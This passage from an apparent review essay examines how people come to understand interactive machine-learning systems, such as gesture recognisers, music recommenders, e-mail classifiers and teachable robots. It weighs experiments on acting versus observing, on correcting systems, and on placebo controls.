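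The workers' accounts stayed stable, but the reason is less certain. Tullio and colleagues think the consistency makes the interviews more trustworthy, since people had to describe the whole system afresh each time. But describing it every week may also have encouraged people to repeat what they had said before. The workers also had little need for the display, which could not even detect whether the manager was in the office. They could already judge whether a manager was free by looking at the door and listening for voices. In just nine of the 43 short surveys completed at the screens, respondents said they relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt.

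By the end, several office workers said they had little confidence in their explanations, whereas the AuPair users in the basic-tutorial group had become more confident. Neither group's overall understanding of its system had become significantly sounder, although the AuPair users, unlike the office workers, could correct their system.

### Later studies of everyday use

More recent studies also suggest that people can become familiar with a system without changing their account of it. Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, gave 12 people a tool that used a large language model to help write the opening posts of Twitter threads about science. Each person used it in ten sessions over three weeks. They could see and edit the instructions that the tool sent to the language model at each step, then look at the new output.

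Long and colleagues found that users needed a little over four sessions on average to become familiar with the tool. After that, users could anticipate its output and rated it as more useful than before, mainly because they valued being able to edit the instructions. But the way they described its role did not change significantly, which the researchers report as no change in their mental models. The researchers did not test whether the descriptions matched how the tool worked, so the result does not show how good the users' structural understanding was. Users did gain functional understanding from use, because they learned to anticipate the output.

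People use commercial recommenders for much longer, but studies of these users have rarely checked what they know. Porcaro and Monaldi (2025), in *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, interviewed 21 Italians and concluded that the listeners used music platforms routinely but lacked a critical understanding of how the recommenders worked. The interviews averaged 17 minutes, began with one broad question about music, online platforms and how well algorithms reflect musical realities, and did not include a test. One listener explained that the system analyses what people listen to and suggests similar music, or music that others with the same tastes have enjoyed. This is a fair summary of two common recommendation methods, so at least some users know more than the study's conclusion suggests.

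In interviews for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), 13 participants said they had worked out how recommenders operated by observing the systems' behaviour or by guessing. Sixteen named their own behaviour, such as clicks, searches and viewing time, as an important influence. Nine had tried to "train" a recommender by deliberately changing what they engaged with. Some reported that content they had dismissed kept coming back, which weakened their sense of control. These people had a plausible idea of what information the system used and could act on it, but they could not reliably tell from the results whether a particular action had worked.

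### Comparing AuPair with the Wekinator

Kulesza and colleagues did not try to explain why their result differed from the earlier one with gesture recognisers. They described the earlier study as showing that repeated use taught people "the most salient aspects of how the system worked". Fiebrink and colleagues had reported a narrower finding, that the musicians learned to give better examples and found out what their models could do.

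The table compares the two studies. "Stated" means the papers give the facts for both studies, and "partly inferred" means the facts for at least one study are deduced from how the system worked. Neither paper presents any of these differences as the cause of the contrast.

| | Wekinator | AuPair | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the inputs? | The user, by making gestures | The system picks the songs; the user supplies a starting artist and corrections | Stated |
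| Delay before the user can judge a result | Usually a few seconds for retraining, then an immediate response to each gesture | Probably several songs, since one song says little about a station | Partly inferred |
| Number of hidden attributes | Varies with the device: a trackpad gives two numbers, the cello bow at least eight | Uncounted, but probably many more: acoustic measures and a large vocabulary of descriptive words | Partly inferred |
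| Does a right answer exist? | Not for the instruments; yes for the cellist's bowing labels | No, only the listener's taste | Stated |
| User's goal | To build a working instrument or gesture recogniser | To hear music they like, as paid participants in a study | Stated |
| How did researchers measure understanding? | Written answers, software logs and observation | Six scored questions, asked twice | Stated |

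The most important similarity is that both systems accepted corrections. AuPair users could rate songs, explain what was wrong with them and set rules for a whole station, a wider range of corrections than the musicians usually made. Yet the AuPair scores did not go up, which suggests that being able to correct a system is not enough to teach people how it works. Correction may still help when other conditions are right, and the pattern in the extra-tutorial group is slight evidence of this.

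Whether a task has a right answer is also unlikely to explain much. The students had no objective standard for their instruments, and the AuPair users had none for their playlists, yet ten of the 21 students said they had learned to give clearer examples. But the students knew which sound they had paired with each gesture, so they could tell when a model failed to reproduce the pairing. A listener who asks for "more energetic" music has no particular song in mind to compare with the one that plays.

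Delay and control over the inputs are more promising explanations. A musician who wonders how her model will respond to a half-raised hand can raise her hand halfway and find out. An AuPair user who wonders how the station treats slow garage rock has to wait for it to play some, or change the guidelines and listen to what follows. Boulard and colleagues, whose players steered the cartpole, argue that seeing the effects of one's actions in real time is key to learning quickly. Their players did learn quickly, but all got immediate responses, so the study cannot show how much worse they would have done with a delay.

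The difference in goals may matter because it affects how much people experiment. The students had to produce two working systems and prepare for a concert, and the cellist wanted a recogniser for her own performances. The AuPair users could do what the researchers asked by listening to the radio. They could also get a reasonable station by skipping songs, without learning why any song had played.

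### How much of the contrast comes from the measures?

Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured understanding. Fiebrink and colleagues asked people what they had learned, and many gave specific examples. If Kulesza and colleagues had relied on the same kind of question, they might well have reported learning too, because people in the basic-tutorial group felt more confident after five days. The musicians might have shown little improvement on a six-question test, depending on the questions.

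The AuPair questions asked which action would best achieve a goal, and knowing that is close to functional understanding. The two studies therefore can't be separated by saying that the Wekinator study measured functional understanding and the AuPair study measured structural understanding. Structural knowledge would help with some of the AuPair answers, such as choosing "Merseybeat" over "oldies", but a person could in principle learn from experience that specific words work better. The basic-tutorial group therefore showed no significant improvement on a test that practical experience could have helped them pass.

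The timing of the tests may explain more of the difference. The AuPair scores measured only what people learned after a tutorial and some practice. The musicians had also had demonstrations or help, but they described everything they had learned since they started, including the easy early discoveries. An AuPair user who learned on the first day that a low rating changes what comes next would have shown no improvement by the fifth.

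Differences in measurement are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Hitron and colleagues also tested knowledge twice, and the children who both labelled and tested gestures improved. These children had some guidance and answered different questions from the AuPair users, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the children's improvement suggests that some of the gains people report with gesture systems would still appear under a stricter test.

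## Why might acting on a system teach more than watching it?

Musicians could test the Wekinator whenever they liked, but AuPair's listeners mostly had to wait for a song that revealed something about how the system behaved. Psychologists have compared acting with watching in much simpler settings, where the experimenters decide what people see and know exactly what there is to learn. Acting often helps, though not always for the expected reason. People can also learn to control a system well without being able to describe it.

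### Intervening and observing

Someone who only watches a system can see which things occur together, but often cannot tell which causes which. Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, give the example of a chain in which bronchitis causes coughing and coughing causes insomnia. If a man has stopped coughing, his bronchitis has probably improved. But if he stopped because someone gave him a cough suppressant, we cannot infer anything about his bronchitis from the change, although he will probably sleep better. An action that directly sets one part of a system, called an intervention, disconnects that part from its usual causes, so whatever changes afterwards is likely to be an effect of the intervention.

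Lagnado and Sloman asked 33 students at Brown University to work out what caused an imaginary rocket to launch. High temperature produced high pressure 80% of the time, and high pressure launched the rocket 80% of the time. Neither high pressure nor a launch ever occurred without its cause. In an observation task, the students saw the temperature, pressure and result of 50 tests. In an intervention task, they ran 50 tests themselves and set either the temperature or the pressure each time. Every student did both tasks, one with the rocket and one with a perfume that worked the same way. After each task, they chose the most likely of five causal diagrams.

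After observing, the students strongly favoured a wrong diagram, in which temperature and pressure each affected the launch separately. The rocket launched in 16 of the 50 tests, always with both temperature and pressure high, so their mistake is understandable. They never saw high pressure with low temperature, which would have shown directly whether temperature mattered in its own right. A student who set the pressure to high would see low temperature about half the time, and the rocket would launch just as often then as at a high temperature.

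After intervening, more students chose the correct diagram than any other, but their choices overall did not differ reliably from random picking. Their estimates of likelihood improved more clearly. Once someone knows the pressure, the temperature makes no further difference to the chance of a launch, and 19 of the 33 students gave answers consistent with this after intervening, compared with eight after observing.

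Intervening also created a new source of error. High pressure never occurred naturally at a low temperature, but students who had set the pressure to high had often seen the two together. When asked how likely high pressure was at a low temperature, they gave answers close to the frequency they had seen. Lagnado and Sloman point out that the students may simply have been reporting that frequency. But a listener could make a similar mistake with a music recommender by treating songs she had requested as evidence of what it would have played anyway.

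*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (2004), by the same researchers, reported four more experiments. Again, people who intervened identified the correct diagram more often than people who observed, and two of the experiments ruled out better information as the explanation. The last experiment supported an explanation based on timing, in which people who have just done something can take whatever changes next as its effect. This cue is useful, but it works only if effects follow promptly and nothing else changes in the meantime.

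People may not have to carry out interventions themselves to learn from them. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) reports that from the age of six or seven, children could use their own interventions to identify a causal chain, and that those who made more informative interventions drew more correct conclusions. In a second experiment, children who neither chose nor carried out the interventions did just as well. Their performance was unrelated to how informative the interventions were, so they may have been learning in a different way.

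### How a few tests can replace many observations

Another advantage of acting is that people can choose to look at the cases they would learn the most from. A small calculation shows how large this advantage can be.

Suppose a music service predicts whether a listener will like each song and shows the prediction. Hannah has mostly given high ratings to fast garage rock. She wonders whether the service now favours garage rock or fast songs, and thinks the two are equally likely. Both hypotheses lead to the same prediction for 90% of songs. For example, under either one, the service should predict that she will like fast garage rock but not slow jazz. The hypotheses lead to different predictions for the other 10%, such as slow garage rock. On those songs, the true hypothesis matches the service's prediction only 80% of the time, because other things also affect what the service predicts.

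If the service expects Hannah to like a slow garage-rock song, the odds in favour of the genre hypothesis rise. This result has a probability of 80% if the service goes by genre and 20% if it goes by speed, so the odds increase by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The opposite result would reduce them by the same factor. With logarithms, these multiplications become additions. A song on which the hypotheses disagree adds ln 4 to the log odds of the true hypothesis 80% of the time and subtracts ln 4 the other 20%, for an average gain of:

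(0.8 − 0.2) × ln 4 = 0.6 × 1.386 ≈ 0.83

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 20, or about 3.0. At 0.83 per informative song, Hannah needs about 3.6 informative songs. Only one in ten of the songs that come on is informative, so she will need about 36 songs if she just listens, but about four if she looks up songs on which the hypotheses disagree.

These figures describe how fast the evidence builds up on average. Two results in favour of the true hypothesis bring the odds only to 16 to 1, so if Hannah insists on passing 20 to 1, she needs three more results for it than against it. That takes an average of five informative songs, or about 50 songs heard passively, so testing is still ten times as fast.

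Delayed answers can remove the advantage of acting. Suppose the service answers Hannah's requests only after ten more songs have played, and she waits for each answer before choosing her next test. Her 3.6 tests then take 36 songs, about as many as a passive listener needs. If she also learns from the songs she hears while waiting, she needs about 18, half as many as the passive listener. She could save time by sending several requests together, but if she were correcting the service instead of looking up songs, she would not know which correction had caused a change.

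Changing two things at once can make a test worthless. If Hannah looks up a slow jazz song, it differs from her usual music in both genre and speed, so the service is equally likely to predict that she will dislike it under either hypothesis. That result doesn't change the odds between the hypotheses, no matter how many such tests she runs. She would have the same problem if she asked a station for more garage rock and faster songs at the same time, because getting more fast garage rock would not show which request had worked.

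### Prompt, missing and misleading feedback

Learning by acting on a system also depends on getting feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgements, from "wicked" ones, where the feedback is missing or misleading. Experience tends to correct mistakes in a kind environment, but in a wicked one it can leave them in place or even make people more confident in them.

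An employer might study the records of current staff to find out what makes a good employee. The records leave out everyone the employer turned down, so they cannot show whether those people would have done well. A spam filter can create a similar problem. Its user soon sees any spam that reaches the inbox, but someone who never opens the junk folder could use the filter for years and believe that it never puts genuine mail there.

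By this standard, the Wekinator was a fairly kind learning environment. AuPair was a less kind one, because its listeners often could not tell why an unwelcome song had come up.

### Who learns from a chosen test?

Hannah already knows which two hypotheses to compare, but people usually have to think of their own. *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010) studied how well 180 students at New York University did this. The students saw circles that represented television aerials and varied in size and in the angle of a line across them. Each aerial received either channel 1 or channel 2. The channel depended on only one of these features for half of the students and on both for the other half.

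A third of the students designed their own circles and saw which channel each one received. Another third saw circles the computer generated at random. Each of the remaining students saw the circles that a student in the first group had designed, in the same order. All the students completed eight rounds, each with 16 training circles followed by 32 test circles.

The designers were more accurate than both other groups, whether the channel depended on one feature or both. Students who saw a designer's circles had the same information as the designer but did no better than students who saw random ones. Circles close to the boundary between the channels were the most informative, and designers whose circles were closer to it scored higher. The students who watched did not benefit from seeing circles closer to the boundary. When the channel depended on one feature, those who received the most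 informative circles tended to do worse, though this trend narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

One explanation is that a circle chosen to settle a doubt mainly helps a person who has that doubt. *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) develops this idea and argues that people who choose their own data collect what suits the hypothesis they have in mind. However, some of the designers' advantage in the 2010 experiment may have come from having more time. They could spend as long as they liked on each circle, while the others saw it for a quarter of a second before the channel appeared.

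In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the 2014 experiment online. People who designed their own circles outperformed people who saw random ones by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. As in the original, people who saw the designers' circles did worse than the designers. Other participants both watched and designed. Those who watched first improved more than those who designed first, and they designed more informative circles. This fits the idea that AuPair's users needed some explanation before they could learn much from their own actions.

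Experiments disagree about whether choosing examples helps when the rule involves both features. MacDonald and Frank found an advantage, while Markant and Gureckis found one in 2010 but not in 2014. Markant (2016), in *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning*, argued that the benefit depends on which rules people think of. He let 112 people choose all their own examples, which were dials like the circles above for some people and rectangles for others. The table shows how accurately they classified new shapes.

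| | Rule based on one feature | Rule based on both features |
|---|---|---|
| Dials (size and angle) | 94% | 71% |
| Rectangles (width and height) | 81% | 88% |

A dial's size and angle are easy to tell apart and hard to combine, so people tend to think of rules about one or the other. With a rectangle, they notice the overall shape or size, which depends on both width and height. Everyone could test whatever they liked, but they did best when the features they noticed matched the true rule. A second experiment, with 120 people, used amounts of fertiliser and another chemical instead of shapes and produced a broadly similar pattern. This could be a serious difficulty for users of a recommender like AuPair, because a listener can hear how fast a song is but not how rare the words are that people use to describe the artist.

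People may also choose tests that cannot prove them wrong. Peter Wason's experiments in the 1960s are the classic evidence that people rarely look for cases that would refute their ideas. If Hannah believes that the service goes by genre and looks up only fast garage rock, nearly every result will seem to support her, even if the service goes by speed. But Markant, Settles and Gureckis found in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty* that people prefer examples that help them decide between two possibilities at a time. Such examples do test people's ideas, though they may be of little use if neither possibility is correct.

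Some people also test AI systems without being asked. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 chess players choose each move together with an AI partner. On each turn, the player could choose the type of piece and let the partner choose the move, or the other way round. In interviews, some players said that when a move was obvious, they had picked a role to find out how good the partner was. One let it choose the piece to see whether it would move a threatened piece to safety.

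This test was well chosen because the player knew the right answer and immediately saw the partner's choice. But the researchers did not measure whether such tests gave players a more accurate mental model. Another player became convinced that the partner was deliberately making worse moves as the game went on, although the researchers had fixed its strength at the level of an intermediate club player. Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues argue in *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2021) that teaching a machine-learning system can also be a way to test it, because users can see how each example changes the result.

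### Control without description

People often act on a system because they want a particular result, and they may get it without discovering the rule. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied this with simulated systems, including a sugar factory. The participants chose how many workers to hire on each turn and tried to keep sugar production at a target level. If W is the number of workers in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, the rule is:

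new P = 2 × W − previous P

The program kept P between 1 and 12, and on about two-thirds of turns it moved the result up or down by 1. Without the random change, a manager who hires 800 workers after an output of 5,000 tons gets 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. If she hires 800 again, she gets 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, or 5,000 tons. The same action has very different results, which makes the rule hard to notice. In another version, participants chose how friendly to be towards a simulated person, whose replies followed the same kind of rule.

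With practice, people became significantly better at controlling these systems but no better at answering questions about them. Some psychologists took such results as evidence of implicit learning, in which people learn something they cannot put into words. But some questions required predictions, such as how much sugar the factory would produce after a change in the workforce. So people who had learned to control the factory did not necessarily know how it would respond in other situations, and even their functional understanding may have been narrow.

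Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation for one of the 1984 results. Nine of the ten correlations between control and questionnaire scores were negative, although only one was significant by itself. Buchner and colleagues pointed out that people who control the factory well stay close to the target and so see only a small part of what it can do, while the questions covered the rest as well.

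In an experiment with 38 students, those who saw a wider variety of changes in a factory's output during the second half of the task controlled the factory less well (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). In a second experiment with 81 students, half had to aim for a new target in each of three rounds. These students saw more kinds of change than those with a constant target (an average of 39.5 compared with 31.1) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 compared with 9.7), so seeing more of the system's behaviour was not enough to improve their answers. Still, someone who quickly gets a recommender to play pleasant music may learn less about it, like the students who controlled the factory well, because they rarely hear what it does under other conditions.

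Whether people can describe a rule also depends on how easy it is to notice. In *Interactive tasks and the implicit–explicit distinction* (1988), Berry and Broadbent concluded from two further experiments that the salience of the relationship between a person's decision and the resulting action was crucial. Geddes explains in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning* (1997) that researchers made the rule easier to notice in the task with the simulated person by making each reply depend only on what the participant had just done, instead of also on the previous reply. Participants could then describe the rule.

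Geddes showed that people can also discover the harder rule when that is their only goal. He gave participants 30 turns with the simulated person. Those who tried to produce a particular attitude learned to control the replies but could not state the rule, as in the 1984 study. Those who tried only to find the pattern could state it. Participants with both goals did not learn the rule, perhaps because trying to control the replies left them too little attention to work it out.

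In another of his experiments, people watched exchanges produced by participants who had been trying to control the replies. The watchers were looking for the pattern, and they learned the rule without choosing any of the actions. Under these conditions, people's goal mattered more for learning than whether they acted themselves. This may be relevant to AuPair, whose listeners mainly wanted to hear music they liked.

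## Does correcting a system make people understand it?

In Geddes's experiment, the people who only watched still learned the rule. This is some evidence against the idea that people come to understand an interactive machine-learning system by seeing its decision, correcting it, and then seeing what changes.

The idea combines the claim that people must complete every step of the loop to understand the system with the claim that completing the loop is enough. Each step could plausibly help. The decision gives the user an example of how the system behaves, and correcting it may make them think about what went wrong. Seeing how the system then changes is in effect a small experiment. Researchers could find out which steps matter by removing them one at a time and testing what people understood, but most of the relevant experiments altered several steps together or measured something else, such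 as trust.

### Teaching with and without seeing the result

In the closest test, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, asked 26 staff and students at Monash University to teach a simulated robot to reach either of two goals on a grid. For each demonstration, participants chose a starting square and steered the robot along a route from it. After every five demonstrations, a learning algorithm estimated what reward for each square would explain the chosen routes, then calculated the robot's best move from every square.

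One group then watched five animated runs of the robot acting on what it had learned. The runs included successes and failures in about the same proportion as the robot would produce across the whole grid. The other group saw no runs until they had made their last predictions. Both groups saw the percentage of squares from which the robot would reach a goal. Everyone gave the same kind of input and every robot changed in response, but the second group could see that change only in the percentage while they were making their predictions.

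After the first and last sets of demonstrations, participants predicted the robot's next move from five random squares and its final destination from five more. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five. The destination scores exclude six people because of a data-processing error.

| | After the first set | After the last set |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, runs shown | 2.31 | 4.00 |
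| Next move, runs not shown | 1.54 | 3.31 |
| Destination, runs shown | 3.30 | 4.80 |
| Destination, runs not shown | 1.90 | 3.90 |

Seeing the robot's runs helped people make significantly better predictions on all four comparisons. People who did not see the runs also improved significantly, and one of them put this down to remembering how they had trained the robot.

Part of that improvement may have come from the robots getting better. A well-trained robot does roughly what its teacher wanted, so by the end a teacher could predict it well just by saying what they would have done themselves. This may also explain some of the difference between the groups' final scores, because everyone who saw the runs ended with a robot that reached a goal from every square, while four people in the other group did not.

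The scores after the first set are less open to this objection. Neither group had seen its own robot act before giving those demonstrations, so the robots should have been about equally good. Destination questions had three possible answers (one goal, the other, or neither), so random guessing would get about 1.7 out of five right. People who had taught the robot without watching it scored 1.9, while those who had also watched five runs scored 3.3, before they had a chance to correct anything they saw.

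The advantage did not grow afterwards. On next moves, people who saw the runs improved by 1.69 and the others by 1.77. On destinations, the gains were 1.5 and 2.0, although those who saw the runs already scored 3.3 and had less room to improve. The clearest benefit in this experiment came from watching the system's decisions, and there is little sign that further rounds of correcting them added to it.

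People without the runs did have trouble knowing what to teach next. One participant "saw no change" in the percentage and gave up. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood what the robot had learned, so a survey alone would not have shown the difference in their predictions.

### Telling the system why it was wrong

A label shows that a system made a mistake but not what caused it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (2015) describes a way for users to correct the system's reasons as well. The researchers built EluciDebug, a program that looks like an e-mail reader and sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders.

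EluciDebug's classifier combines two kinds of evidence, the words in a message and the number of messages already in each folder. Suppose it estimates that "goal" makes up 8% of the words it counts in hockey messages and 2% in baseball messages. If the folders are equally full, a message whose only counted word is one "goal" is 8/2 = 4 times as likely to be about hockey. If the baseball folder held four times as many messages, the two kinds of evidence would cancel out:

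odds of hockey = (1/4) × (8/2) = 1

The program shows both parts of this calculation for every message. A word cloud displays the words that affected the prediction, with larger type for stronger evidence and a colour for each topic, and a bar chart shows the folder sizes. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses. Users can add or remove words there, or drag a bar to change how much a word matters. The classifier updates its predictions at once, and the program marks the ones that changed. An undo button lets users experiment without doing lasting damage.

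Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as they could. Forty used the full program. The other 37 used a version that showed its predictions without reasons and accepted only labels. People using this version labelled an average of 182 messages each. Those using the full program labelled an average of 47, and also added about 35 words, removed eight and adjusted 18.

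For the test, the researchers gave participants three short messages about swimming and tennis and told them that the software had been trained only on these. Participants then predicted how it would classify 12 new messages and explained why. The researchers scored only the explanations, because people could have guessed the classifications. Users of the full program averaged 15.8 points out of 24 and the others averaged 10.4, which is the 52% gain reported in the paper.

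The questions covered three things, each worth up to eight points. Obvious words are ones anyone would connect with the topic, such as the word "hockey" when the topic is hockey. Subtle words have no such connection but happened to appear in the training messages.

| What decided the classification | Labels only | Full program |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words | 2.8 | 6.8 |
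| Folder sizes | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Only the difference for subtle words was significant, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the overall gain. But during the test, users of the full program could see a list of the important words, like the one in EluciDebug. They still had to know what the list meant, but they did not have to work out which words it should contain. The list did not help with questions about folder sizes, and most people in both groups got none of these right, even though the full program had been displaying folder sizes for half an hour.

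The experiment also cannot show whether the explanations or the richer corrections produced the gain, because the same people received both. People might have learned as much from seeing the reasons and correcting only labels. Or, as the researchers expected when they designed the program, dragging the bars may have made people pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have ignored. Testing these possibilities separately would require at least two more groups, one that saw explanations but could correct only labels, and one that could adjust words but did not see the reasons for each prediction.

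The people who only labelled messages repeatedly corrected a classifier that responded to them, but most of what they could explain afterwards was what anyone would have guessed beforehand. They were not tested at the start, so they may have learned a little, but half an hour of correcting labels clearly did not give them a good structural understanding of a fairly simple classifier.

Labelling messages did produce good training data, so a person can evidently improve a system a great deal without finding out how it works. EluciDebug's classifiers used a small set of words, and with that restriction the full program's users had more accurate classifiers than the label-only group, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers later rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's were more accurate, scoring 0.94 against 0.87.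 That group had supplied almost four times as many labels.

### Corrections that went nowhere

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that varied explanation and correction separately. Each had 180 participants, recruited online, who saw a classifier's decisions on 20 hockey and baseball e-mails. Half of the participants also saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. A third of all participants could not correct the classifier, a third could confirm or correct its labels, and a third could tell it which words to use. The classifier was about 76% accurate in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

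The only measure of understanding was how strongly people agreed that they understood how the model made decisions. With the more accurate classifier, explanations increased this agreement, but the effect was barely statistically significant, and correcting the model made no significant difference. With the less accurate classifier, neither explanations nor corrections had a significant effect.

The researchers told participants that the classifier would use their corrections after the twentieth e-mail, but they never updated it during the study or showed any new decisions. They did this to separate people's reactions to correcting from their reactions to the results of correcting. The experiments therefore suggest that correcting does not by itself make people feel they understand a system better, but they did not test what happens when people see a correction take effect.

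Participants also predicted what the classifier would do with an e-mail it had previously got wrong. In the first experiment, 82% of those who had given corrections expected it to get the e-mail right, which was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. But 53% of those who had given none expected the same. Many of these people thought the system would learn from its mistakes, though it had no way to detect them.

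Trust followed a different pattern from understanding. With the less accurate classifier, people who could correct it were less frustrated and trusted it more. The opposite was true of people who saw explanations, which often highlighted words that had little to do with either sport. Someone who loses trust in a classifier after seeing this may well understand it better than someone who still trusts it.

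In another experiment, correcting a system lowered people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes that an AI system had supposedly drawn around human faces. The researchers had drawn all the boxes themselves. One group corrected the boxes, believing that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and waited through a 45-second pause for the supposed update. The other group only said whether the boxes were right.

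The researchers also set the accuracy of the boxes in advance. It rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Every participant saw 18 faulty images in total.

Among the 153 people in the analysis, those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate than those who did not, whether it was getting better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable, since people had to redraw the wrong boxes but could quickly approve the right ones. The lower estimates do not show that these people understood the system less well, because the analysis did not establish which group's estimates were closer to the truth.

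The question that came closest to measuring understanding asked how much the system had changed. People reported the most positive change when their system had improved, less when it had stayed the same, and the least when it had got worse. Correcting the boxes made no significant difference to these answers. This is one of the few comparisons in which people saw the same decisions and differed mainly in whether they corrected them. However, the corrections had no effect on the system, so they could not have taught people how it responds to them.

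Some people still concluded that the system had responded to their corrections. Those whose system happened to improve agreed more strongly that it was using their corrections properly than those whose system stayed the same. The first group had corrected the system and later saw better results, so it must have seemed that their corrections had worked.

### When a robot asks the questions

In both of those experiments, people judged cases that the researchers had picked. In a technique called active learning, the system itself selects the examples whose predictions are least certain and presents them to a person to label. This can reduce the number of examples the system needs. It also means that the person no longer has to decide what to test.

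In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) studied this with a humanoid robot called Simon. Twenty-four people taught it simple concepts using coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle on top of any square. Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the examples so far. Where it could, it asked about a combination of shapes that split those rules as evenly as possible between yes and no. If eight rules remain and four predict each answer, one reply eliminates four, and two more such questions can leave a single rule.

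Everyone taught Simon in four sessions, which differed in when it asked questions. It asked none in the first session. In the others, it asked after every example, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited it to. Teachers could also test Simon at any time by showing it a combination and asking what the combination was.

When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate how well it had learned. When it asked questions, it learned better, and people's estimates of its accuracy were closer to the truth, though too low. Many kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. The researchers had suspected that constant questions might make teachers disengage and leave them with worse mental models, but people estimated Simon's accuracy better when it asked questions.

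Amershi and colleagues, who include Maya Cakmak, later described the study differently. They wrote that the stream of questions had led to a decline in users' mental models of how the robot learned, and that some participants reported they would "lose track of what they were teaching". The evidence for this decline is what people said about their experience. Their reports matter as a warning about engagement, but the one comparison of teachers' beliefs with the robot's actual performance is evidence against a decline.

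That comparison has weaknesses too. The session without questions always came first, so people had more practice by the time Simon started asking. People also taught a different concept with each method, and some concepts may have been easier to judge. A teacher's estimate of how often a robot will be right is also little evidence of whether the teacher knows what rule it has learned.

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) describes a small pilot study in which nine people taught an earlier version of Simon, which asked questions by pointing, looking and changing the colour of its ears. One man, who followed every request, stopped keeping track of what might confuse the robot, but he was still confident, correctly, that it had learned all four concepts perfectly.

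Five of the seven people who saw the gestures did not recognise them as requests for particular examples. One interpretation was that red ears meant the robot was angry. About 30% of these five people's examples gave Simon no new information, compared with 16% for the two people whose robot made no such gestures. Chao and colleagues think the gestures gave people inaccurate mental models and discouraged them from working through the possibilities systematically. With so few participants, none of this is statistically reliable, but it suggests that information from a system can make things worse if the user does not know how to interpret it.

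### Controls that do nothing

Simon did learn from its teachers' answers, but users of commercial systems often cannot tell whether a control has any effect. *The illusion of control* (2018) reports two studies, one based on interviews and one online, in which people used settings to adjust a social media feed. They were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not behave as expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting was working at random.

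*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later found a much smaller effect. In the experiment, 762 adults from across the United States browsed a Twitter feed with a working "popularity" slider, a fake one that put the posts in random order, or no slider. The fake slider increased satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same.

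The researchers considered several reasons why a fake control might please people. Users might expect it to improve the feed, enjoy clicking, like having the option even if they never used it, or prefer a random mix of posts. Satisfaction rose only among those who used the sliders, which fits the first explanation. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a set of 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, also gives reason to doubt that merely offering control has much psychological effect. Letting people choose between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning, rarely made them feel more likely to get the result they wanted.

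Even the small effect is a reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of understanding. A person who is pleased because they think a fake slider improved their feed has misunderstood the slider. They could find this out by moving it back and forth and comparing the results, but on a real platform the feed would change anyway as new posts arrived. Hsu and colleagues point out that platforms seldom document exactly what a control such as "Not interested in this post" does or give users an easy way to check. The people in the recommender interviews who kept seeing content they had dismissed faced the same difficulty.

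### Is the loop necessary, and is it enough?

The table shows which parts of the loop each of the main experiments included.

| Experiment | Decision shown | Correction given | System changed in response | Change seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | One group only | Everyone, by demonstration | Yes | As behaviour or only as a percentage |
| *Principles of Explanatory Debugging* | Everyone; reasons for one group | Everyone; one group could also correct words | Yes | Everyone |
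| Smith-Renner and colleagues | Everyone; reasons for half | Two-thirds | No | No |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | Everyone | One group only | No | Only changes planned in advance |
| Cakmak and colleagues | When the teacher tested the robot | Everyone, with or without the robot's questions | Yes | When the teacher tested the robot |

None of these studies compared what people understood after correcting a system that really changed with what others understood after only watching the same changes. Judging whether correcting a system helps people understand it therefore requires other evidence as well.

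There is fairly strong evidence that people do not need to correct a system to understand it. AuPair's users gained structural understanding from 15 minutes of instruction, and they kept it. The cartpole players learned to steer an agent that their actions never altered. After one set of demonstrations, and before responding to any of the simulated robot's mistakes, people who had watched the robot could predict its behavior better than people who had not. People can also learn from finding out whether a system's decisions were right, without correcting them.

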